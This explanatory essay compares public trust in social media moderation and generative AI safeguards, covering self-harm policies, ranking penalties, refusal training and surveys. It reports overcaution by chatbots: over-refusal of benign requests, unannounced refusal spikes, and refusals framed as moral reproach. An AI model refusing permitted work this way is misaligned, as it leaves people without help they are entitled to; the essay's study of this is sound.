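# Why people trust social media moderation and generative AI safeguards differently

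## How feeds and generative models are moderated

Social media companies and AI companies both limit what their users see. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, decides which posts to remove and which to show to fewer people. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, decide which requests their models will answer and how fully. Surveys only partly support the common claim that the public accepts how social media companies moderate their feeds but distrusts the limits AI companies put on their models. Where this gap in trust does appear, research on perceived risk offers four possible explanations: how much dread a technology provokes, how new it is, how much control people feel they have over it, and whom they see as causing the harm. Whether trust follows the amount of harm that gets past each kind of moderation is a separate question.

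Feed moderation means removing, demoting, labelling or declining to recommend content that users have already posted. Generative AI safeguards are the training, filters and rules that limit what a model will produce in response to a request. Self-harm is a useful example for comparing the two because both social media and AI companies have published detailed rules on it, and similar words can come from a person in danger, a person in recovery or a novelist.

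### From a post to a feed

On a large platform, programs called classifiers scan what users post and estimate how likely each piece of text, image or video is to break a rule. Users can also report posts, but most enforcement starts with the software. In *How technology detects violations* (2023), Meta reported that, for most kinds of violation, its technology found more than 90% of the offending content before any user reported it. That percentage covers only content on which Meta eventually acted, so it leaves out posts that both the software and users missed.

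After a classifier flags a post, either the software or a human reviewer decides what to do with it. In a March 2026 notice, *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, Meta committed to "AI-first enforcement" wherever newer systems have consistently outperformed the existing ones in tests. People still make the decisions with the most serious consequences, such as the final decision on an appeal against a disabled account.

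Meta's *Taking action* groups moderation outcomes into remove, reduce and inform. The company's self-harm rule, *Suicide, self-injury and eating disorders*, uses all three. Meta removes posts that encourage suicide or self-injury or give instructions for it, along with graphic images and posts that mock victims. A photograph of healed scars in a post about recovery stays up, but only adults can see it, behind a warning screen. A written admission of self-harm also stays up for adults, and Meta sends its author the details of support organisations. Following expert advice, Meta leaves a live video running when someone announces an intention to attempt suicide, because a friend or relative who is watching may call for help, and cuts it when the threat turns into an attempt.

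Meta also demotes posts that its software predicts are likely to violate its rules but that have not yet been confirmed as violations, according to its *Content Likely Violating our Community Standards*. Demotion lowers a post's place in the feed without removing it. If a later check confirms the violation, Meta removes the post. Meta's *Types of Content We Demote* lists the system's confidence in its prediction and the author's record of past violations among the factors that determine how far a post drops.

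The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published an outline of its recommender system, the software that chooses and orders the posts in each user's feed. In the May 2026 version, the system gathers candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from accounts they don't. For each post, a model then predicts the probability of fifteen possible reactions from the user, from liking it to reporting it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, which is positive for likes and shares and negative for blocks and reports, and adds up the results to get the post's ranking score. After the ranking, a separate filter removes posts in categories such as spam, violence or gore.

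A demotion can enter a score of this type as a multiplier:

score = penalty × sum of (weight × predicted probability of each reaction)

The weights, probabilities and penalty below are invented for illustration. A classifier has flagged post A as possibly encouraging self-harm, and post B is a holiday photograph.

| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like (weight 1) | 0.10 | 0.08 |
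| Probability of a reply (weight 5) | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| Probability of a report (weight −50) | 0.001 | 0 |
| Score before the penalty | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Penalty | 0.4 | 1 (none) |
| Final score | 0.06 | 0.10 |

The penalty moves post A from above post B to below it, as would any multiplier under two-thirds. Before any rule applied, post A had already lost a quarter of its score because of the chance that somebody would report it. If the system has several hundred candidate posts and the user scrolls through thirty, the user may never see post A, though it remains on its author's profile.

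A platform can also decline to recommend a post to people who do not follow its author. Meta does this with posts behind a warning screen, according to *Eating Disorder Awareness Posts* (2025), a ruling by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions. An author whose post Meta has removed can appeal to Meta and then to the Board, which reviews only some cases and can overturn Meta's decision.

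These arrangements change, sometimes in ways that users can hardly see. Meta's *Content Distribution Guidelines*, a log of changes to its demotions, records that the company dropped fourteen guidelines in July 2025. One of them, *Unsafe Reporting About Suicide*, had covered news articles that describe suicide in a celebratory or promotional way. Such articles were on Facebook both before and after the change, which could affect only their place in the feed.

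### From a request to an answer

The developer of a generative model shapes its behaviour in advance and adds checks that run during the conversation, rather than sorting a stock of posts.

Developers begin shaping a generative model's behaviour through its training data. OpenAI reports training GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on more than 10 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of text filtered for quality and safety. Developers can't filter out everything on a subject like self-harm, because a model trained without any text about it would be poor at recognising a user who hints at it.

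The developer then trains the model to refuse all or part of some requests. OpenAI's older method taught a model either to comply in full or to refuse, depending on how harmful the request looked. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* illustrates the problem with this method using a request for the exact electrical specifications needed to set off fireworks. Either a display technician or someone building a bomb could send that request. The company's o3 model, which was trained with the older method, treated it as harmless and gave the figures. GPT-5 withheld them, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for a supplier.

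The difference arises because OpenAI scored GPT-5's answers in training instead of trying to classify the requests. It penalized answers that broke its safety policies, more heavily for more serious breaches, and rewarded safe answers for being helpful. A refusal could also earn this reward by offering a useful alternative. OpenAI found that when models trained this way made mistakes, the mistakes were less severe. This is plausible, because misjudging the user's intent no longer leads the model to give a full answer. But OpenAI chose the example, and a licensed technician might well have preferred o3's reply.

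Developers leave less room for partial answers about self-harm. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse to give instructions for suicide or self-harm and to show local helplines (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). When training Claude, Anthropic rewards compassionate replies that steer the user towards human help. It judges which replies are appropriate using human feedback, material it has generated itself, and advice from in-house experts.

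Generative models are also moderated through written instructions, which the developer or an operator (a business that builds a product on someone else's model) can place before the user's first message. Anthropic publishes the instructions it uses on its own site, Claude.ai, including guidance on sensitive conversations. OpenAI ranks operators' instructions above the user's. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, reports tests in which users try to override operators' instructions.

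Instructions of this kind can compensate for a weakness left by training. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, had become worse in some respects at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that revised instructions on Claude.ai had largely dealt with the problem. Those instructions apply only to Claude.ai, though, and an operator who offers the same model in another product writes its own and may not think to address this weakness.

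Classifiers run alongside conversations with a generative model, as they do on a feed. Some block a request or an answer. Anthropic's self-harm classifier on Claude.ai shows a banner with helplines in the user's country. Anthropic also designed it to respond to fiction about suicide and to users who want to help somebody else, so a novelist may see the banner too.

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) notes that nobody applies company policy by hand when a model produces an answer. People may review a conversation afterwards. For example, since May 2026 an adult can nominate a trusted contact in ChatGPT. If OpenAI's automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. A small trained team then reviews the case, and OpenAI aims for this to happen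 within an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short message that asks them to check in with the user but doesn't include anything the user wrote.

Developers also restrict or deny service based on age. OpenAI (2025) estimates users' ages and, when in doubt, gives them the under-18 version of ChatGPT, which has tighter limits on topics such as eating disorders. Anthropic allows only adults to use Claude.ai. If a user mentions being under 18, a classifier flags the conversation for review, and the company disables the account once it confirms that the user is a minor.

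### Two kinds of error, and who notices them

Both systems can let harmful material through or block harmless material. A model's refusal of a harmless request is usually called over-refusal. Where a classifier is used, the company has to choose how suspicious a post or message must look before the software acts. Lowering that threshold catches more harmful material but also more harmless material. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it had deliberately set its safeguards to be cautious and that benign requests would sometimes trigger them.

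The Oversight Board's 2025 ruling describes the second error on a feed, under the same Meta rule that governs self-harm. Two Instagram users in the United States had posted sets of pictures for Eating Disorders Awareness Week. One described their own illness. The other, who said they were a mental health professional, gave advice on how to talk about people who look underweight. Meta's software flagged both posts in early 2025, when the personal story had been up for more than two years. Human reviewers judged both to be violations. The reviewer of the advice post could see only one of its pictures, which advised people not to guess anyone's clothing size. Meta removed that picture and barred the user from live video and advertising for 30 days.

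Both users appealed, and a reviewer found each post harmless. Meta's process required another review, but the pictures failed to load in the next reviewers' software, and Meta left the posts down. It restored them only after the Board took up the cases.

The users knew that something had gone wrong because their own posts had disappeared. Their followers couldn't tell, since a feed shows no gap where a post would have been. Demotion is even harder to detect, because the person who wrote the post may notice only a fall in readers. More people see the harmful posts that a feed lets through, and any of them can report one. Reporting is less effective against self-harm posts, because people who go looking for them have little reason to complain about finding them.

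The user who asked for a harmful answer may be the only person who sees it, and may have wanted it or be in no state to judge it. Developers therefore rely on monitoring and testing to catch what users don't report. Signs of self-harm are difficult to detect with either method, because the danger may not be clear from any one message. OpenAI tests Astra on conversations in which the user's intent emerges only from the context, and has built a safeguard that carries warning signs over from one conversation to another. Anthropic found the same difficulty when it tested its late-2025 models. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk, but in 86% of longer exchanges.

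Outsiders can check some of this from the documents that developers publish. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, highlighted the decline in handling self-harm and criticised Anthropic for reporting it quietly under a reassuring headline. The criticism has some force. Anthropic disclosed the decline, but in the same paragraph that describes the models as generally performing much like their predecessors.

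Over-refusal is the easiest error for users to notice because they get a refusal instead of an answer. It is harder for them to tell whether the cause is the model's training, an operator's instruction or a separate filter, and the company may have changed any of these without notice. Dai and colleagues repeatedly asked several models to reproduce Wikipedia text on 421 social issues. Refusals were uncommon, with rates between 1.2% and 3.9% across the models, but they changed over time without any announcement. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 began to refuse far more material about Israel.

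The wording of a refusal may not help the user find its cause either. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, put 200 harmful requests to 16 models and found that most of the models justified their refusals on ethical grounds more often than by citing a developer's policy. A user who gets such a reply to a harmless question is reproached, with no mention of the company that set the limit. Feed users, by contrast, mostly see the posts that moderation has let through and seldom encounter moderation itself. The two groups may therefore have quite different experiences in mind when asked about moderation.

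### Trust, acceptance and the company behind the rule

Trust here means a stated belief that a system or its operator will act competently and in one's interest. Acceptance means continuing to use the system, or leaving its rules to the company, with or without trust. Someone who thinks Meta is careless but stays on Instagram because their friends are there accepts its moderation without trusting it. Someone else may trust Anthropic's safeguards but have no use for a chatbot. Usage figures measure acceptance, while survey answers about confidence in a company measure trust. Comparing usage figures for social media with survey answers about AI would therefore show a gap even if people trusted both equally.

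People can also trust a rule more or less than they trust the company that applies it. In the eating disorder cases, the Oversight Board found Meta's rule clear enough and its purpose, protecting health, legitimate. The failures were in the reviewers' judgement, the software they used and the handling of appeals. The Board sent Meta 14 questions about how it enforces the rule, and Meta answered none. A reader of the ruling could reasonably lose confidence in Meta while still trusting the rule. Conversely, an adult whom OpenAI has mistaken for a teenager may believe that the company applies its age policy faithfully but object to its policy of treating users as children when their age is in doubt.

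With generative models, it is harder for users to tell whether a rule or its enforcement has failed. Anyone can compare a post that Meta has removed with the published rule, as the Board did. AI companies also publish rules, but how a model applies them depends on training that users cannot inspect, so a bad refusal might reflect a bad rule or a good one that the training failed to instil. Survey questions seldom separate these two failures. A person who dislikes a company's rules and a person who likes them but doubts that the company follows them may both say that they don't trust it to moderate content.

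## What surveys show about trust in each

Pollsters seldom ask directly whether people trust a company's moderation. They more often ask whether people believe what they read on a platform, what they think of the company behind it, or who should set its rules. The most useful surveys ask about social media and generative AI in the same words, because different wording alone may produce a gap in the answers. In the main surveys of this kind since 2024, answers to only one question show a clear gap in the direction of the common claim.

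### Political news

The broadest of these surveys is *What do people want?* from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford. In October 2024, the polling company Ipsos asked people online how much they trusted different kinds of platform as a source of news and information about politics. It surveyed about 2,000 people in each of eight countries: Argentina, Brazil, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Spain, the UK and the US.

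On average across the eight countries, 30% of people trusted social media and 38% distrusted it, while 27% trusted generative AI and 33% distrusted it. Net trust (trust minus distrust) was −8 points for social media and −6 for generative AI. The Reuters Institute advises readers not to treat differences of two points or less between single percentages as meaningful, and a difference between net scores is even less certain. Trust in the two technologies was therefore about equal, and far below trust in search engines, which 55% of people trusted.

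Trust varied by country. In South Korea, more people trusted generative AI (24%) than social media (18%), mainly because social media had a worse standing there than in any other country surveyed. Opinions about AI were also less settled, with about 40% of respondents either neutral or without a view, compared with 32% for social media. Only 7% had used a chatbot for political news in the previous week, while 41% had used social media for it, so many people were probably rating AI on what they had heard. Their views may have changed since, as chatbot use has grown.

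Other answers in the same survey were less favourable to social media than to AI. Across the eight countries, 47% of people thought social media was systematically biased towards certain political views and 33% thought it was not. For generative AI, the two groups were about equal. In Germany, people who thought social media was bad for society outnumbered those who thought it was good by 27 points, compared with 9 points for generative AI. In the US, opinion was negative about social media by 8 points and positive about AI by 2. These results suggest that the public is not generally more suspicious of AI than of social media.

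These results don't measure trust in moderation, though. Someone who distrusts political posts on Facebook may distrust the people who write them, Meta's choice to show them, or both.

### Who should set the rules

The Reuters Institute found a gap between social media and generative AI when it asked who should have greater responsibility for policies on what content a platform allows. In the survey reported in *Most people want platforms (not governments) to be responsible for moderating content*, respondents could choose the platform itself, the national government or "don't know". Between 61% and 63% chose the companies for social media, search engines, video networks and messaging apps. For generative AI, 48% chose the companies and 39% chose governments.

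A drop of at least 13 points is too large to dismiss as noise. Even so, more people on average chose AI companies than governments. The UK was the clearest exception, with 50% favouring the government. Governments slightly led AI companies in the US and Germany, and a slight majority in Spain preferred the companies.

A question like this shows which of two institutions people prefer, but not how well they think either performs. A respondent who thinks that Meta moderates badly but that the government would do it worse will choose Meta. The Reuters Institute found signs that many people reason this way. People who felt that social media had harmed them personally were only slightly more willing to let governments set the rules, although the difference should have been large if choosing the companies meant being satisfied with them. Majorities in every country also wanted platforms to be held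 responsible for false information that their users post, including 65% of Americans, with 24% against. When Ipsos asked who divides society and who brings it together, politicians scored −55 and social media −13. The 61% to 63% therefore seems to reflect a wish to keep governments out of online speech more than confidence in the companies.

If so, something other than simple distrust of AI companies must explain the lower figure for AI. The Reuters Institute suggests that people may view generative AI more negatively than other platforms, or may see a greater role for governments when a technology is new. The first explanation fits poorly with the finding that people trusted generative AI and social media about equally for political news. The second has some support, since people with a more positive attitude to new technologies in general were more willing to leave AI content policies to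 the companies.

American data from about the same time also suggest that people can prefer government rules for AI companies without having confidence in government. In August 2024, the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, found that 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate it effectively. Two months later, in the Reuters Institute's survey, slightly more Americans chose the government than chose AI companies to set content policies. The two surveys are only loosely comparable, because developing AI responsibly covers much more than content policy.

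Pew repeated its questions in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 59% again had little or no confidence in the companies, while the share with little or no confidence in the government had risen to 67%. Only 8% had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in the companies, and 5% in the government.

Confidence in government regulation moved in opposite directions in the two parties. Between the two surveys, during which time a Republican president took office, the share of Republicans who lacked confidence fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose by 20 points to 74%. Democrats are now also more likely than Republicans to lack confidence in the companies, by 65% to 53%, whereas in 2024 there was no meaningful difference. If Americans faced the Reuters Institute's forced choice today, their answers might depend heavily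 on party.

The 59% figure shows that most Americans doubt AI companies, but Pew's results include no matching question about social media companies, so it isn't evidence that Americans doubt AI companies more.

### Support for limits on AI output

The common claim also implies that people are suspicious of the limits themselves. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, tested something close to this. In March 2024 they surveyed 1,756 people in the United States and 1,800 in Germany, using online panels with quotas for characteristics such as age and sex. They asked how important four criteria were to people when choosing an AI service, on a scale from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important). The average answers were:

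| Criterion | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and reliable results | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Measures against illegal, dangerous or harmful output | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Efforts to reduce bias | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Encouraging positive values and an aspirational view of society | 4.55 | 4.43 |

The second criterion is close to a definition of generative AI safeguards, and people in both countries rated it well above the midpoint of 4. Germans put it ahead of accuracy. Support was weakest for a company using its model to promote a vision of how society should be. People seem to distinguish between a developer that withholds bomb-making instructions and one that tries to improve users' values.

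Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also measured support for free speech. In earlier research on social media, including some of their own, people who cared more about free speech were often more opposed to moderation by companies or states. With AI, people who supported free speech more strongly gave slightly more importance to safety measures, accuracy and reducing bias. Each extra point on the free-speech scale went with 0.08 of a point more importance for safety measures, and this effect was stronger in Germany than in the US. The safest reading is only that commitment to free speech did not turn people against AI safeguards.

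One possible reason, according to Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, is that people do not regard a model's output as equivalent to human speech. When Meta removes a post, somebody loses the chance to say something, whereas a user whose request ChatGPT refuses loses an answer but can still say whatever they like. This explanation is plausible, but the survey didn't test it, and the contrast with social media comes from separate studies with different questions and samples.

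The question's wording also made it easy to agree, since few people will say that preventing "illegal, dangerous, or harmful content" is unimportant. The question did not mention over-refusal, so the fireworks technician might give safety measures a 6 and still resent GPT-5's answer.

These results suggest that most people want AI companies to limit their models, at least in general terms. But someone can consider safety measures important without trusting the company to carry them out.

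### Health information and responsible use of AI

Newer surveys that ask about both technologies in the same words tend to find less trust in social media than in generative AI. *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, Pew, 2026) reports a survey of 5,111 US adults from October 2025. People who got health information from a source, even rarely, were asked how accurate it was. Of those who got it from social media, 7% called it extremely or very accurate and 47% called it not too accurate or not at all accurate. For AI chatbots, the figures were 18% and 23%. Most chatbot users chose the middle answer, "somewhat accurate".

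Only people who used a source rated it, which may make chatbots look more trusted than they are. Some 59% of adults never got health information from a chatbot, compared with 38% for social media, and people who distrust chatbots may be among those who have never tried one for this purpose. Two other results suggest that this does not fully explain the gap. Of people who at least sometimes got health information from chatbots, 61% also got it from social media, so many of the same people rated both. The gap also remains after accounting for how often people used each source. Among frequent users of each, 45% rated chatbots as highly accurate and 24% said this of social media. Among less frequent users, the figures were 13% and 3%.

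Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) compares trust in companies rather than in information. It asked Americans whom they trusted to use AI responsibly, and no company or institution it tested had more people trusting it than distrusting it. AI companies scored −14, large technology companies −18 and social media −23. For social media companies, the question covers only their use of AI, which is a small part of what people think of when they think of Facebook. Still, if the public particularly distrusted AI companies, the answers to this question should have shown it.

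Trust in individual platforms can differ from trust in "social media" as a category, which combines platforms such as YouTube and X. In November 2025, the communications firm Proof Strategies surveyed 1,501 US adults and found that 37% trusted AI searches to provide reliable information, as Government Technology reported. YouTube, the most trusted social platform, was slightly ahead at 41%.

Overall trust in social media may also be changing. Semafor reported that social media scored lowest of any business category in a global survey of trust, but was the only one to improve on the year before.

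The table below sets out the main results from questions that pollsters asked about both technologies.

| Question | Social media | AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust as a source of political news, eight countries, 2024 | 30% trust, 38% distrust | 27% trust, 33% distrust | Reuters Institute |
| Companies should have greater responsibility for content policies, eight countries, 2024 | 61–63% | 48% | Reuters Institute |
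| Accuracy of health information, rated by users, US, 2025 | 7% high, 47% low | 18% high, 23% low | Pasquini and colleagues |
| Net trust to use AI responsibly, US, 2026 | −23 | −14 | Morning Consult |

### Company reputations

People also cite the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of well-known American brands by reputation, as evidence about trust in the two industries. Axios' *Americans don't trust social media companies with AI* (2024) reports a score of 71.8 for OpenAI, compared with 60.7 for ByteDance, then the owner of TikTok in the US, 59.6 for Meta and 58.8 for X. The pollsters classed the three social media companies' scores as "very poor". All four companies' scores had fallen since 2023, and OpenAI's drop of 5.8 points was one of the largest on the list.

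A reputation score covers much more than trust and has little to do with moderation. The Harris Poll first asks a national sample to name the companies with the best and worst reputations, then asks a second sample to rate some of the 100 most visible ones on several dimensions. In 2024 the chipmaker Nvidia ranked first overall, helped by top marks for vision and growth, but eighth for trust. OpenAI may likewise have gained from seeming successful, which is unrelated to what ChatGPT refuses.

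Some companies also run both social media platforms and AI chatbots. Alphabet, which scored 77.6, owns YouTube and the Gemini chatbot, and Meta has a chatbot as well as its social networks. Their scores can't be divided into one part for social media and another for AI.

The 2024 figures don't show whether the lead still holds in 2026. Harris has since changed its formula, dropping growth, innovation, values and good causes and adding relevance. Axios (2026) reports that this changed scores by only 0.1 points on average. Axios also says each person rates three companies on seven dimensions, while The Harris Poll (2026) says each person rates two companies on six. Both report about 325 raters for each company.

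In the 2026 ranking, Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th, according to Axios (2026). The two companies sell similar products, so treating "AI companies" as a single group can hide large differences in trust. OpenAI's score had also become more partisan. Republicans rated it one point higher than Democrats did in 2024, and by 2026 the gap between the parties was 12 points. Anthropic's gap was one point, even though it had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Keeping those safeguards evidently did not prevent a high ranking, but the scores can't show whether it helped.

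Social media companies still had poor reputations in 2026. Giles (2026), in *Which companies have the best and worst reputations, according to Americans?*, reports that Americans viewed TikTok, X and Meta less favourably than Apple, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft.

### How far people accept feed moderation

The claim that the public accepts feed moderation is doubtful, judging by the survey question that comes closest to asking about it. In June 2020, the Pew Research Center (2020) asked Americans how likely it was that social media sites intentionally censor political viewpoints they find objectionable. About 37% thought it very likely, 36% somewhat likely, and 25% unlikely. About four years later, 83% thought it likely, according to MediaPost's *Pew Finds Republicans And Democrats Agree On Something*.

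More than four in five people suspect political censorship, a result that comes close to measuring trust in moderation as distinct from trust in content. People who think a company removes opinions because it dislikes them think it applies its rules in bad faith. However, "somewhat likely" is a weak commitment, and the question didn't measure how often respondents think such censorship happens. A respondent may also suspect Meta of bias in political disputes but have no complaint about how it treats posts on self-harm. Even so, the result makes it difficult to describe the public as comfortable with feed moderation.

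In 2020 the suspicion was especially strong among Republicans, 90% of whom thought censorship was likely. People on the left share it, too. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 69% of people on the right in the US thought social media was systematically biased, compared with 52% on the left. In Argentina, 71% on the left and 48% on the right thought so. Whether people think the platforms favour their opponents seems to matter more than their ideology.

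Pew hasn't asked an equivalent question about chatbots, such as whether AI companies train their models to avoid opinions the companies dislike, so the 83% figure for social media can't be compared with one for chatbots. The closest substitute is the Reuters Institute's question about systematic bias, on which social media did worse.

Many Americans also want stricter rules for children than the companies now have. In the Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 194* (2026), a survey of 9,750 adults in May and June, 56% supported a ban on social media for anyone under 16, 21% opposed it and 23% were unsure. Larger majorities wanted social media companies to require parental consent before a minor opens an account (85%), to verify users' ages (78%) and to limit how long minors can spend on their sites (78%). Support for age checks had risen 7 points since 2023, and support for time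 limits had risen 9.

The ban had more supporters than opponents in both parties and every age group, and parents of children under 18 were more likely than other adults to favour it, according to the Pew Research Center's *Majority of Americans support banning social media for kids under 16* (2026). A parent might support a ban because of lost sleep or time away from friends, which even perfect moderation of individual posts would not prevent. But people who believed that moderation had made feeds safe for teenagers would have less reason to support a ban. The measures short of a ban would leave the companies to check ages and enforce limits, so people who support those measures are dissatisfied with the present rules but willing to let the same companies apply stricter ones.

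### Use without approval

Most people still use social media, which is usually cited as evidence that they accept how companies run it. But they may be resigned to it instead. In 2019, the communication scholars Nora Draper and Joseph Turow used the term "digital resignation" to describe people who want control over the information companies hold about them but feel unable to get it. The term can also apply to moderation. Someone who distrusts Meta but stays on Instagram for their friends is resigned if they also see no way to change how the company runs the feed.

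Some of the survey evidence fits this reading. In the Reuters Institute's data, 90% of people who used social media for political news were concerned about misinformation online, against 83% of those who didn't, so people can use a feed without being at ease with it. Support for banning under-16s from social media fits too. It comes from a population in which most adults use social media, so people are willing to back a proposed restriction on a service they still use.

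But users can be worried without being resigned. The Reuters Institute prefers the term "platform ambivalence", meaning that people value what platforms give them but dislike much of what comes with it. In seven of the eight countries, people were more likely to say that social media had a positive effect on them personally than a negative one, by 44 points in Argentina and 38 in Brazil. Those who reported a positive effect have a reason to stay other than helplessness. Resignation is a more plausible explanation in Germany, where the balance was −5. To distinguish resignation from ambivalence, pollsters would have to ask dissatisfied users whether they felt able to leave or to change anything, which the Reuters Institute did not do.

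As with social media, some people use AI without approving of it. In Pew's survey of February 2026, 49% of US adults used chatbots and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Because those shares total 108%, at least 8% of adults must have used chatbots while doubting the companies, and the real overlap is probably much larger. Six in ten adults also read the AI summaries at the top of search results, which many of them will not have asked for.

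The main difference may be that chatbots are still easier to avoid. Gottfried and colleagues found that about half of American adults did not use them, and that 45% of those non-users gave distrust of their accuracy as a major reason. Someone who leaves Facebook out of similar distrust may lose a neighbourhood group or a way to reach relatives abroad. Equal distrust could therefore keep more people away from chatbots than from social media.

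The surveys therefore support the common claim only as a difference in acceptance. In 2024, people in eight countries were less willing to leave content policies to generative AI companies than to social media companies. But on most of the trust questions that covered both, people trusted AI as much as social media or more. No pollster has yet directly asked the same group of people whether Meta's decisions about posts and OpenAI's decisions about requests are competent and in the user's interest. Such a survey would be more useful if it included a wrongly removed post and a wrongly refused request, since people who support safety measures in general may judge them differently after seeing a mistake.

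## How perceived risk is measured, and where social media and AI fall

The surveys show how much people trust social media and AI but explain little about why. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied a similar puzzle, which is why people's fear of a technology often has little to do with the harm it does. Car crashes kill and injure many more people each year than nuclear power does, for example, yet nuclear power often feels less safe. To find out what makes a hazard feel risky, researchers ask people to rate many hazards on the same set of scales. This method, known as the psychometric paradigm, can also help show whether generative AI feels riskier than social media, and in what way.

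### From ratings to factors

*How safe is safe enough?* (Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) applied the method to 30 activities and technologies. Researchers still use much the same nine scales. People rate how voluntary exposure to a hazard is, how much those exposed can control it, how new it is, and how soon it kills. They rate how well it is understood by those exposed and by scientists. They also rate how fatal its consequences are, whether it kills people one at a time or many at once, and whether people can think about it calmly or feel great dread.

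Researchers then average each hazard's ratings on each scale and look for scales whose scores rise and fall together across the hazards. They use factor analysis, a statistical technique, to replace each such group of scales with a single factor. Two factors, dread and unknown risk, became standard after Slovic's 1987 article *Perception of Risk*. Dread covers fear, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and often lack of control. Unknown risk covers newness, delayed effects and poor understanding by the public or by science.

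A small example with invented averages, on scales from 1 to 7, shows how four scales can become two factors:

| Hazard | Feeling of dread | Fatality | Newness | Unknown to science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Handguns | 6 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| A new sweetener | 2 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| A laboratory-made virus | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise together perfectly, and 0 means they have no consistent relation. Here the correlation is 0.96 between the feeling of dread and fatality, and 0.99 between newness and scientific uncertainty. Correlations between scales from different pairs all lie between -0.19 and 0.19. Two numbers for each hazard can therefore replace four with little loss of information. Averaging each pair gives handguns 6.5 for dread and 1.5 for unknown risk, and gives the sweetener 1.5 for dread and 5.5 for unknown risk. A real factor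 analysis would weight the scales instead of just averaging them, but the results would be much the same.

Slovic reported that dread mattered most in how people perceived risk. They saw the hazards that scored high on dread as the riskiest and wanted governments to regulate them strictly. If people dread AI more than social media, that might help explain why fewer of them were willing to leave AI's content policies to the companies.

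### Generative AI beside social media

Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025) make the closest comparison of social media and AI in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*. In April 2025 they surveyed 300 Italian workers who used digital tools in their jobs, about half of them in IT. Each person rated seven digital hazards for overall risk, from 1 to 7, and then on nine scales similar to those above. The researchers averaged five of the scales into a dread score and the other four into an unknown-risk score.

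| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread | Unknown risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential theft | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI had the highest score for unknown risk, almost a point above social media sharing. The two differed by only 0.13 on dread. Yet people rated generative AI as much less risky overall than social media sharing. In this sample, at least, a technology could seem new and poorly understood without seeming especially dangerous.

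Among individuals, too, those who felt more dread about generative AI tended to rate it as riskier (a correlation of 0.47), but their unknown-risk scores were almost unrelated to their overall ratings (−0.05). For social media sharing, the correlations were 0.26 and −0.04. People disagreed more about the overall risk of generative AI than about that of any other hazard on the list.

Participants who knew about computers still found AI unfamiliar. Carbone and colleagues sorted the participants into four profiles according to their ratings, and generative AI had the highest unknown-risk score in all four. In the profile with the most self-rated expertise in cybersecurity, 78% of members worked in IT, and members gave generative AI 4.07 for unknown risk, against 2.93 for social media sharing. The profiles overlap a good deal, so they are better read as tendencies than as distinct types of people.

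These results don't show that people fear feeds more than chatbots, because the social media item described making personal information available to other people through sites such as Facebook and TikTok. Users do that themselves, and it mainly endangers their privacy. A recommender system that shows a teenager posts about self-harm is a different hazard, which participants didn't rate. Four of the other items were forms of cybercrime or tools for it, which may have led participants to judge generative AI as a threat to their data and consider it mild compared with malware.

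*Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) introduced a larger dataset, the Basel Risk Norms, which covers 1,004 sources of risk. About 150 people rated the overall risk of each source from −100 (safe) to 100 (risky), and about 47 people rated each one on the nine scales. Artificial intelligence is one of the sources, but the article gives no ratings for it or for social media. *Using data visualization to understand risk perception*, from the Center for Cognitive and Decision Sciences, describes an event at which participants charted AI's profile beside those of older risks such as handguns, but it does not give the figures either.

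Even with the missing figures, we would learn little about the perceived risk of chatbots. Hussain and colleagues finished collecting ratings on 10 October 2022, weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few people would have associated "artificial intelligence" with a chatbot refusing a request. Older surveys have the same problem. WeLiveSecurity (2017), a security news site, listed AI among six digital hazards in a survey of 15 hazards, but had no item for social media.

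### Ratings of AI and ratings of its safeguards

People's ratings of AI's risk do not measure their trust in its safeguards. A person may think a chatbot could do great harm but trust OpenAI to prevent it, or may see little danger in chatbots and resent their refusals. Carbone and colleagues defined generative AI for their participants as technology that produces original text, images and videos, and did not mention any limits on what it will produce. Participants could have been rating a model without safeguards, the harm that gets past safeguards, or something else.

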